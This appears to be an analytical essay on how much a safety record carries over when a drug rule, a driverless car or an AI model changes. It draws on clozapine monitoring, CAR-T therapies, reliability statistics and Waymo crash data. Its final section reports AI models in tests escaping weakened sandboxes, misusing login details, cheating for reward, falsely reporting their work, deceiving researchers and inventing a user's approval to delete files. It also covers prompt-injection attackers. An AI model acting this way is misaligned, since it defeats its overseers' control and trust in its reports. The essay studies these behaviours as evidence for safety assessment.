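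A later comparison suggests that the tests may have prevented fewer cases than Novartis assumed. In *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, the European Clozapine Task Force cites a pooled analysis of 108 studies with 448,647 patients. About 0.9 percent developed severe neutropenia, and the share was the same in studies from before and after testing began in 1990. One patient in 7,700 died of it, which implies a fatality rate of about 1.4 percent among severe cases. In comparison, 35 percent of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986 were fatal. Doctors now treat the condition better, and regular tests probably let them catch it earlier, but the worst cases may also have been over-represented in early reports.

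### Ending the programme without a lower risk

In 2015, the FDA merged six manufacturers' registers into one programme, which worked so badly that the agency never fully enforced it. In 2016, the manufacturers estimated that 52 percent of patients would lose access to the drug if pharmacies insisted on seeing a current test result in the system. Insurance records show that, under the resulting lenient enforcement, new patients had a median of two to three tests a month in their first six months instead of the required four. The FDA's studies still found very few deaths. This finding is less reassuring about neutropenia itself, because doctors can miss it if they don't test for it.

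The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's training of doctors and pharmacists was unnecessary (Psychiatric News, 2024). In February 2025, the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part, and in June it formally ended the programme. The FDA still recommends the same schedule of tests. According to the FDA (2025), the risk is greatest in the first several months but never falls to zero.

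In its briefing document, the FDA called its assessment of clozapine's risk unchanged, because the lower recent figures might not apply to all patients. It did not claim that the drug was safer than it had thought in 1989, but it had found that doctors now knew about the danger, that most patients were being tested at least some of the time, and that the paperwork was keeping people from a drug they needed. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other drugs. Clozapine has many other serious side effects, so the programme explains only part of this gap. But undertreatment also carries serious risks. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24 percent of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care to prevent it within two years, compared with 32 percent of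 those on another drug.

Evidence on the later years of treatment is mixed. In the veterans' study, which the FDA (2024) published in the addendum, the rate from the fifth to the eighth year was 1.6 per 1,000 patient-years, eight times the lowest rate in the Novartis data. This is based on only four cases, and the veterans were older and sicker than most patients. Two of the four had recently increased their dose, and the other two had just started another drug. In Japan, by contrast, *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found two cases in 11,361 patient-years after the second year, or about 0.2 per 1,000. If late cases often follow a change in treatment, doctors could test more often after such changes instead of testing every patient every month.

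The original limits also often kept people with naturally low neutrophil counts from starting or continuing clozapine. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent have such counts, with no known disadvantage. The FDA set separate thresholds for people with naturally low counts in 2015, 26 years after it approved the drug.

### CAR-T cell therapies

The FDA relaxed the rules for CAR-T cell therapies much sooner. These treatments use a patient's own immune cells, which a laboratory modifies to attack a blood cancer. Within days or weeks, the cells can cause a dangerous inflammatory reaction called cytokine release syndrome, or damage the nervous system. After approving the first of these therapies in 2017, the FDA required hospitals to keep tocilizumab, a drug for the inflammatory reaction, immediately available. Patients also had to stay near the treatment centre for four weeks (Eglovitch,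 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

In June 2025, the agency ended the special programme for all six approved therapies. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) attributes the decision to doctors' established experience and guidelines for managing the two reactions. As with clozapine, the hazard remained but doctors had become better at handling it. The reactions appear within weeks of treatment, so eight years was long enough to learn about them.

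It was much too short for slower harms. The modified cells may cause new cancers, and AJMC (2025) reports that follow-up for these continues for 15 years after treatment. Nobody who received the first approved therapy after its launch will complete 15 years of follow-up before 2032. If a serious problem appears then, withdrawing the therapy would protect future patients, but doctors could not simply remove the cells from people already treated.

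### Counting patients and withdrawing drugs

Regulators can learn from a medicine's record largely because the medicine stays the same. A clozapine tablet contains the same molecule today as in 1989, so the Novartis register of the 1990s is still evidence about it. Many medical devices, by contrast, reach the market because they are similar to an earlier model. Doctors and pharmacies also record who takes a drug, which provides the exposure data needed to calculate a rate of harm. Most of a drug's harms fall on the people who take it, and they or their doctors can weigh the risk against the benefit. Antibiotics are an exception because resistant bacteria spread to people who never took them. If a drug proves too dangerous, the regulator can stop new prescriptions within days.

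Counts of adverse reactions are often unreliable, however. For most drugs, regulators have no register like the one for clozapine and depend partly on doctors and patients to report suspected harms. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. Errors can also inflate the count. When the FDA checked insurance records for clozapine patients, nine of ten diagnoses of severe neutropenia had no confirming blood test.

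Regulators can also be slow to act on clear results. In 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. The 2022 law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing such approvals.

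## What happens to the evidence when the system is changed

Software, cars and reactors change, unlike drugs, often because their makers have found a way to improve them. A regulator then has to decide how much of the earlier operating record still counts.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) describes a system's reliability as the result of its design, manufacture, use, maintenance and later modifications. A failure rate applies to one combination of these. If any of them changes, the old rate describes a different system, though perhaps a very similar one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. The unit had a good record, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and the unit's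 software could not handle the larger numbers.

Carry-over means using experience with an earlier version of a system as evidence about a changed or new one. For example, Boeing cited experience with earlier aircraft to win early approval for long 777 flights. Most industries allow some carry-over, but how strict their rules are varies a good deal.

### Identical, equivalent or no worse

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has one of the strictest rules. A developer can cite a record as "proven in use" only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They think it reasonable to object that this is too harsh, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, and because assessors have too little evidence to discard any when safety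 targets are very demanding. Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, also provides for proven-in-use arguments about existing software components.

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system "globally at least equivalent" in safety, which means a railway can accept more risk in one place if it removes at least as much elsewhere.

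Rules like these can let safety decline slowly if each version only has to match the one before. If every change made a system 5 percent more dangerous, which is usually too small an increase to detect, twenty changes would make it 2.7 times as dangerous. A regulator can prevent this by also comparing the newest version with the original.

### How much "no worse" proves

Suppose that an old system fails on a known fraction *p*A of demands, and an assessor has confidence *c* that its replacement is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues worked out what this implies. If the replacement is no worse, it fails on at most *p*A of demands. If it is worse, the assessor has not said by how much, so it might fail every time. Its expected failure probability is therefore at most

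*c* × *p*A + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*A)*c*

If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new system is no worse, the upper bound on the new system's chance of failure per demand is about 1 percent, a hundred times the old rate. Almost all of that bound comes from the assessor's 1 percent doubt.

A few tests of the new system remove most of this pessimism, since a system that always failed would fail the first test. Under conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, ten demands without a failure lower the bound to about 4.5 in 10,000, and a hundred lower it to 1.4 in 10,000. No number of failure-free demands can lower it below one in 10,000. Certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one doesn't change this limit, because the two could still be equally good.

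To make a stronger claim about the new system, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old one. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 demands on the new system without a failure, the bound is still one in 1,000. If the assessor also sees a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults, the bound falls to about one in 27,000.

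Assessors seldom know the old system's failure probability exactly. Instead, they have a distribution of possible values. Littlewood and colleagues proved that using this distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse.

A partial improvement to a system can let a remaining fault go undetected in tests that would previously have revealed it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the old system has a fault that makes it fail once in 100 demands, and that otherwise it never fails. If an assessor applies the same prior to the new system and it handles 1,000 demands without failing, the assessor will estimate its expected failure probability at about one in 20 million, since a fault that bad would almost certainly have appeared. But if the engineers have unknowingly made the fault cause failures only a tenth as often, a new system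 with the fault has a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The new system's expected failure probability after those tests is then about one in 25,000, some 800 times higher than the assessor's estimate.

The error is usually smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's average failure probability is about one in 1,000, and the new system handles 100,000 demands without failing. Reusing the old system's distribution gives about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case consistent with the new system being no worse than the old one gives 26.

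All these results depend on *c*, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated it. They suggested estimating it from the history of similar changes. Bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so 50 percent would be a cautious value for a bug fix. The figure could be much higher for a new safety monitor or a formally checked design, but justifying it would require finding out how often such changes had made things worse.

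### When old experience helps

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this reasoning to its self-driving car example, in which 69 million miles without a death were enough because the assessor already believed strongly in the car's safety. If the company then updates the software or moves the car to another city, the number of further miles it must drive without a death depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the change did not make the car less safe.

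| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last case, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor began with a strong belief about the old version but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

Beyond a certain point, more clean driving by the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs. The worst prior puts the doubt about the update on a single possibility, that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not good enough. Every clean mile by the old version makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect. Salako and colleagues expected readers to object to such a belief because experience rarely supports it, but nothing the assessor has said rules it out.

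*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) identifies a condition that does rule it out. The assessor must be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate was. This confidence is reasonable if engineers have added an independent monitor that can stop the car, because the monitor prevents some accidents and, unless they have made a mistake, causes none. It is not reasonable if they have replaced the software with a new program written by better methods, because such methods produce better programs only on average and the old program may have been unusually good.

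With this stronger belief, old experience always helps, but a clean record of the old version, however long, cannot by itself raise confidence in the new version above the assessor's confidence in the improvement. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent sure that a new system fails far less than once in 1,000 demands, and wants 99 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Without old experience, the assessor needs about 3,200 clean demands. With a very long clean record of the old version and 95 percent confidence in the improvement, the assessor needs about 1,650, roughly half as many.

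Old evidence can also replace much less new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that drives in one city through the winter and then the summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of its winter driving and 9 percent of its summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Yet 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

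### Counting a fraction of the old record

A simpler method is to choose such an exchange rate directly and count each old trial as a fraction *w* of a new one. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *w*. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced it in 2000. For *n*₀ clean trials of the old version and *n* of the new one, the probability of each possible failure rate *p* is proportional to

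initial prior × (1 − *p*)^(*w* × *n*₀) × (1 − *p*)^*n*

The old record therefore counts as *w* × *n*₀ clean trials, and the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(*n* + *w* × *n*₀). Suppose an old version has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, and the new one 5 million. The bound is about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles if the old miles count in full (*w* = 1), 0.2 if *w* is 0.1, and 0.6 if the old miles don't count at all (*w* = 0).

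The method is only as good as the choice of *w*, which a developer would like to be high. One way to justify a value is to look at how much earlier updates changed the failure rate. If the rate typically changed by about 30 percent, then even perfect knowledge of the old rate would predict the new one only to within about 30 percent. A record with 11 crashes is already about that precise, so no old record should count for more than 11 crashes' worth of experience, however long it is. If *s* is the typical proportional change and *k* the number of crashes in the old record, this reasoning gives

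*w* = 1/(1 + *k* × *s*²)

With *s* at 0.3, a record with 10 crashes gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with 100 gets 0.1. A developer can check the choice by testing how well several values of *w* predict each past version's crashes from the crashes of earlier versions.

This check works for minor crashes but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to compare between versions. A regulator would have to assume that an update changes the rates of both by similar proportions, but an update that prevents scrapes in car parks may do nothing about a rare failure at speed, or even make it worse. If past updates were small, they are also a poor guide to the effects of a complete redesign. The power prior also discounts old failures as much as old successes. A more cautious approach would count old failures in full unless the developer can show that it has removed their cause.

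### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's safety data. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but their calculation assumed no deaths and no changes to the cars. Waymo updated its software and moved into new cities while accumulating those miles.

The table shows Waymo's successive comparisons with human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earliest, which covers the first 7.1 million miles. The others come from Waymo's update at 170 million miles, a Waymo (2026) blog post and the current data.

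| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployed | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | | | 80% |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

These totals are cumulative, so a bad update can be hard to see. If the injury rate had doubled in the spring of 2026, the last figure in the table would have fallen only to about 79 percent. Subtracting the previous total from the latest one gives an estimate for the newest miles alone. If the human rate stayed the same, the roughly 50 million miles from April to June had between 80 and 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The results have therefore held through whatever updates Waymo made.

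Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, but the crashes come from reports that it must file with the federal government. The human rate for injury crashes includes an upward correction because people don't report about a third of them. Another limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which can't show how many crashes there are per mile. It agrees with Waymo's research that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes have fallen especially far.

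Evidence about the whole industry is weaker. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents per million autonomous miles in the United States fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Other companies publish less mileage data than Waymo, so the estimate depends on a guess about Waymo's share of total miles.

### New cities

For injury crashes, Waymo's rate in one city has been a fairly good guide to its rate in the next. The rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate in the areas where Waymo operates ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo had 65 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90 percent fewer in San Francisco, so its advantage over them carries over between cities less well than its crash rate does.

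The cities' crash rates look less alike when minor crashes are included. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 to see how an insurer might set prices in a new city. The average rate in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin would have predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134. Insurers usually blend a city's own rate with the overall average in such cases, giving the city's rate more weight as its record grows. In Jang's calculation, that weight was 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million miles, and 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million.

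Austin had the highest estimated rate of the four cities, at 10 crashes per million miles, but this is probably too high. Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, and Austin was growing quickly. Waymo's figures imply that Austin added about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than Jang assigned to it for eleven months.

Jang's model made predictions for cities outside its data by measuring how closely each resembled the four cities in it. Its prediction for Miami ran from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles, a range too wide to be much use in setting a price. Its central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all well below the lowest rate in any of the four cities, which is another reason to distrust the model.

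### New versions

Federal crash reports record which version of the software was driving, but not how many miles each version drove. Jang's model gave the most widely used version a crash rate more than ten times that of the other two. A version with few crashes may have driven few miles, so this is weak evidence that the versions differ. Researchers could settle the question if companies published their mileage by version.

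Waymo doesn't restart its crash record after an update. It says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and the crash record to check that judgment afterwards. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a growing view that developers should also argue in the safety case that the product will stay safe over future releases. They can then monitor indicators in service that would show whether the argument was failing.

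How quickly Waymo could detect a bad update from crash data depends on the type of harm. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new version that doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 43 in two months instead of 21, and Waymo would notice. If the new version drove 14 million miles without a serious injury, which would take less than a month, Waymo could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it causes fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers do.

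Showing that a new version is no worse than the previous one is much harder than comparing it with human drivers. Waymo's cars have had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles, so the new version would have to drive about as far without one. That would take the whole fleet around sixteen months. A cautious company would also start with a small part of its fleet. If 5 percent of the cars ran the new version, even the comparison with human drivers would take well over a year, and the company would probably have updated the software again by then.

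## Whether experience with one AI model informs the next

Waymo's cars do the same job after every software update, so the company can compare their crash rates before and after. A new AI model can often do things the old one could not, though people still use it mostly for the same purposes. A developer can learn a lot about some hazards very quickly from billions of conversations with the new model, but almost nothing about others.

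### What counts as one trial

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, which implies at least 1.2 billion conversations a week, or about 170 million a day. If a day passed without a particular harm, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 57 million conversations. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 170 times a day, so OpenAI could tell within a day or so if a new model had doubled the rate. But OpenAI would have to hear about the harm first, and someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

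For deliberate misuse, hardly any of those conversations count as exposure, because a request for a soup recipe could never have led to a biological weapon. If one user in 10 million is seriously trying to make such a weapon, that is 120 people. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the chance of success is about one in 40 per attempt.

Some feared catastrophes depend more on the model than on the user. If a model had a hidden tendency to seize control when it got the chance, every copy would share that tendency, and a billion conversations that offered no such chance would not reveal it. The closest thing to an independent trial is then a whole generation of models. Anthropic has introduced four models in its most powerful series, Claude Mythos. (Since June 2026 it has also offered them to the public as Claude Fable, with stricter safeguards.)

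| What counts as a trial | Trials without harm | Upper bound on the chance of harm per trial (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1.2 billion in a week | 1 in 400 million |
| One serious attempt to make a weapon (hypothetical) | 120 | 1 in 40 |
| One generation of models | 4 | about 1 in 2 |

The last row means that four generations without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about whether a new Mythos model will cause one, so any confidence that it won't has to come from other evidence. The row is not an estimate that the new model has an even chance of causing a catastrophe.

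The first row is also weaker evidence than it seems. At present levels of use, one harm in 400 million conversations amounts to three a week, or about 156 a year. That rate would be very good for minor mistakes but terrible for catastrophes. A week without harm rules out only rates above three a week, however many conversations it included.

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the methods of software reliability to this problem. One trial might be a single answer, but a customer with a billing dispute may need several answers and cares only whether the dispute gets settled. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a customer-service model only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, such as revealing someone's account details, is below 2.5 percent per conversation. If conversations were independent,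 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. They often aren't, because many customers may ask about the same incident and the model may consult the same documents. As a result, 2,000 related conversations can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

A claim like this applies to one version of the service and one group of users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would fail on about 13 percent of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would fail on about 41 percent. Even with the same model, the version changes if the company changes the service's standing instructions, its filters, the documents it searches or the rules that send a request to one model or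 another.

A record kept by product name can mix results from different models, because Fable passes some risky requests to older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Opus 4.8, an older model, produced 95 percent of Fable 5.1's answers in this test, so a log that listed only "Fable 5.1" would mostly have contained results from Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded on 9.8 percent of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

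### How fast the models change

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the first Mythos model made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic announced the fourth Mythos model only seven months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Introduced in 2026 | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 63 |
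| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 84 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 69 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | |

The average interval between Mythos models is 72 days. The FDA took a median of 3.1 years to convert successful accelerated approvals for cancer drugs to regular approval. At this pace, a Mythos model would have about sixteen successors in that time. A harm that took a year to appear, such as a loss of skill among people who rely on the model, would show up about five models later. Outside testers also have little time to learn from one model before they see the next. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates its observations about Mythos 5.2 to September 23, when Mythos 5.1 had been out for 22 days.

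OpenAI has released models at a similar pace. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Companies sometimes keep a model available after releasing its replacement. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release, while OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, after less than five months. A model that stays in service keeps accumulating operating experience, but many of the people doing the most demanding work will have moved to the newer one.

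The number of releases matters less than how much the models change. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the highest score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In its November newsletter, it gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra. That gain took about two months, compared with about four at the earlier rate.

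A general index can't show which dangerous abilities have improved, and these can change faster than the average. Mozilla had used successive Claude models to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Mozilla engineer's statement that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, which was ten weeks old. Even many failed attempts to misuse Mythos 5.1 would provide no evidence about the flaws that only Mythos 5.2 could find.

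The change in biology was smaller but still large for a single step. Anthropic asked experts to estimate how long it would take to reproduce certain research plans without the model that had helped write them. They estimated 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its next danger threshold. But he worries that a company that asks each time whether the new model is much more dangerous than the last one may miss the step that matters.

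### The same test on successive models

If behaviour carries over from one model to the next, a model's score on a test should predict its successor's. Pogorelec reports an Anthropic test in which models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other files and systems. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

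Using Mythos 5's rate to predict Mythos 5.2's would have given an estimate thirteen times too high. The rate for Opus 5.5, a newer model from a less powerful series, would have been almost exactly right. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 was in the safe direction, but its size is a reason for caution about applying one model's record to the next. If rates usually changed this much between models, then under the power prior even the longest record from an earlier model would count for little more than one failure's worth of experience.

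Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 contains a longer series. The company used automated classifiers to search the training of every model since Opus 4.6 for particular kinds of misconduct. The table gives the share of training episodes that the classifiers flagged.

| Behaviour | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, in a large group of coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | 0.06% |
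| False reports about its own work, in shared tasks | 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for recent models | 0.18% |
| Misusing login details, in tasks as old as Opus 4.6 | below 0.01% | none |
| Misusing login details, in all its training tasks | not comparable | 0.43% |

The first two rows suggest that a fair amount carries over from one model to the next. The earlier models' cheating rates differ by less than a factor of four, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 is half the lowest of them. An assessor who had used the earlier rates to predict the new one would have made only a moderate error.

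The last two rows are less reassuring. The misuse of login details had disappeared in the old tasks, but across all of the model's training tasks, including newer ones, the rate of misuse was more than forty times the highest rate any model had shown in the old tasks. This figure includes attempts that the model abandoned. Keeping the tasks fixed makes models comparable, but it leaves out the new kinds of work that developers train each model to do, where an unfamiliar problem is more likely to appear.

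These rates also come from training, where tasks are often deliberately difficult. Zhao distinguishes tests designed to find faults from those that estimate how often faults will cause trouble in use. A study of nine IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A sandbox that a model leaves in 3 percent of scenarios is good for finding such behaviour, but that rate can't serve as an estimate of how often users will encounter it.

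Faults seem to carry over from one model to the next more dependably than clean records do. When Anthropic gave models a login screen but no password, every production model it tested tried to guess one in every trial. An outside partner noticed that Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, had used a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have seen. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Fable 5's record on that test had looked clean because nobody had checked for this behavior.

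A new model can also be better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit restrictions less often than any earlier model and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it helped with misuse more readily than Opus 5, and under pressure it was less honest than other recent models. An assessor using the result about "no worse" replacements would therefore need a separate level of confidence for each hazard.

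Attackers sometimes improve while the model stays the same. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker to plant hidden instructions in coding tasks. Without extra protection on the model, the attacker succeeded in 2.7 percent of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on more varied attacks, and it succeeded against the same model 91 percent of the time. Both attackers had practised on the scenarios used in the test, which is easier than attacking an unknown system. Even so, a model's good record against past attackers is weak evidence that it will resist future ones.

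GPT-6.1 Astra shows that one model's safety record may not carry over to the next, even when the version number changes only slightly. OpenAI expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But according to Gangwar, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and would have missed the problem if it had relied on that model's record instead of testing the new one. Even so, test results are weaker evidence when a model suspects that it is being tested, and Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 had such suspicions without stating them.

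Experience can also raise an estimate of risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators had found these incidents, which the company's own tests had not detected.

### How much experience can build up

A simple calculation shows when carry-over makes a difference. Suppose that each generation of models gets *M* uses before the next replaces it, and that a fraction *w* of all the experience so far still counts for the next one. The effective experience at the end of each generation is *M* plus *w* times the previous total. After many generations, it settles at

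*M* + *wM* + *w*²*M* + … = *M*/(1 − *w*)

The limit of the total is *M* if nothing carries over, 2*M* if half does, and 10*M* if nine-tenths does. The total also takes longer to approach its limit when *w*, the fraction carried over, is high. With *w* at 0.9, it takes 22 generations to get within 10 percent of the limit, which is more than four years at one generation every 72 days.

For harms counted per conversation, *M* is about 12 billion at OpenAI's level of use. That many conversations without harm would put the rate below one in 4 billion even if no experience carried over from the previous model, so the new model's own record soon makes the old one unnecessary. For catastrophes counted per generation, *M* is one. Even if nine-tenths of the experience carried over from each generation to the next, the total could never exceed the equivalent of ten generations, and ten generations without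 a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about one in four per generation.

Carry-over matters most between these extremes. If each generation of models faced 120 serious attempts to make a weapon and all failed, the upper bound on an attempt's chance of success would be one in 40 with no carry-over, and would eventually fall to one in 400 with *w* at 0.9. This is also where a high *w* is hardest to justify, because an attempt with an old model may have failed only because the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

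Releasing models more often, in smaller steps, can leave a company with more relevant experience and fewer surprises at each launch, even though each model builds up a shorter record. This happens if *w* is sufficiently higher for smaller steps. Suppose that experience loses half its relevance in a year, however many releases the year's changes are spread over. A company that releases one model a year then has one year of relevant experience on each release day. A company that makes the same progress in five smaller steps keeps about 87 percent of its relevant experience at each step, and has about 1.35 years of it on each release day. The advantage disappears if an important ability arrives all at once, because *w* for the resulting hazard is then close to zero at that step, however small the step looks on a benchmark.

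### Gradual release and the first critical try

OpenAI has made a similar case for releasing models gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it wrote that it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single moment when AI becomes as capable as people across the board. It argued that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Developers facing one sudden jump could only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

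Firefox shows how experience with one model can help defenders prepare for the next. According to the Mozilla engineer, each Claude model left fewer and subtler flaws for the next one to find, so attackers with Mythos 5.2 face a stronger browser than they would if no similar model had come before it. However, Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic, and an organisation that gets a model at the same time as its attackers has to fix its flaws while they are looking for them. The example also supports giving defenders early access more than releasing a model to everyone.

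The argument fits harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size, such as false answers, leaked personal details or an agent that deletes the wrong files. A developer can count them, change the model and count again. OpenAI earns money from each release, which gives it a reason to prefer this theory of safety, but that doesn't make the theory wrong about these harms.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that developers and society will have time to learn even if models improve very fast. A new ability has little effect until people build products around it and organisations change how they work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals, banks and their regulators demand evidence first. On this view, the pace of model releases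 is a poor measure of risk. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a diagnostic system will have watched it work for three years, although that experience applies fully only if the hospital stays with one version.

This seems right for harms that require many institutions to depend on AI. It is less convincing for weapons, because a person who wants to make one needs no committee's approval, and a single early adopter can be enough to cause harm. AI companies also adopt their own new models quickly. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Neither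 slow adoption nor an outside regulator delays the first exposure inside the company.

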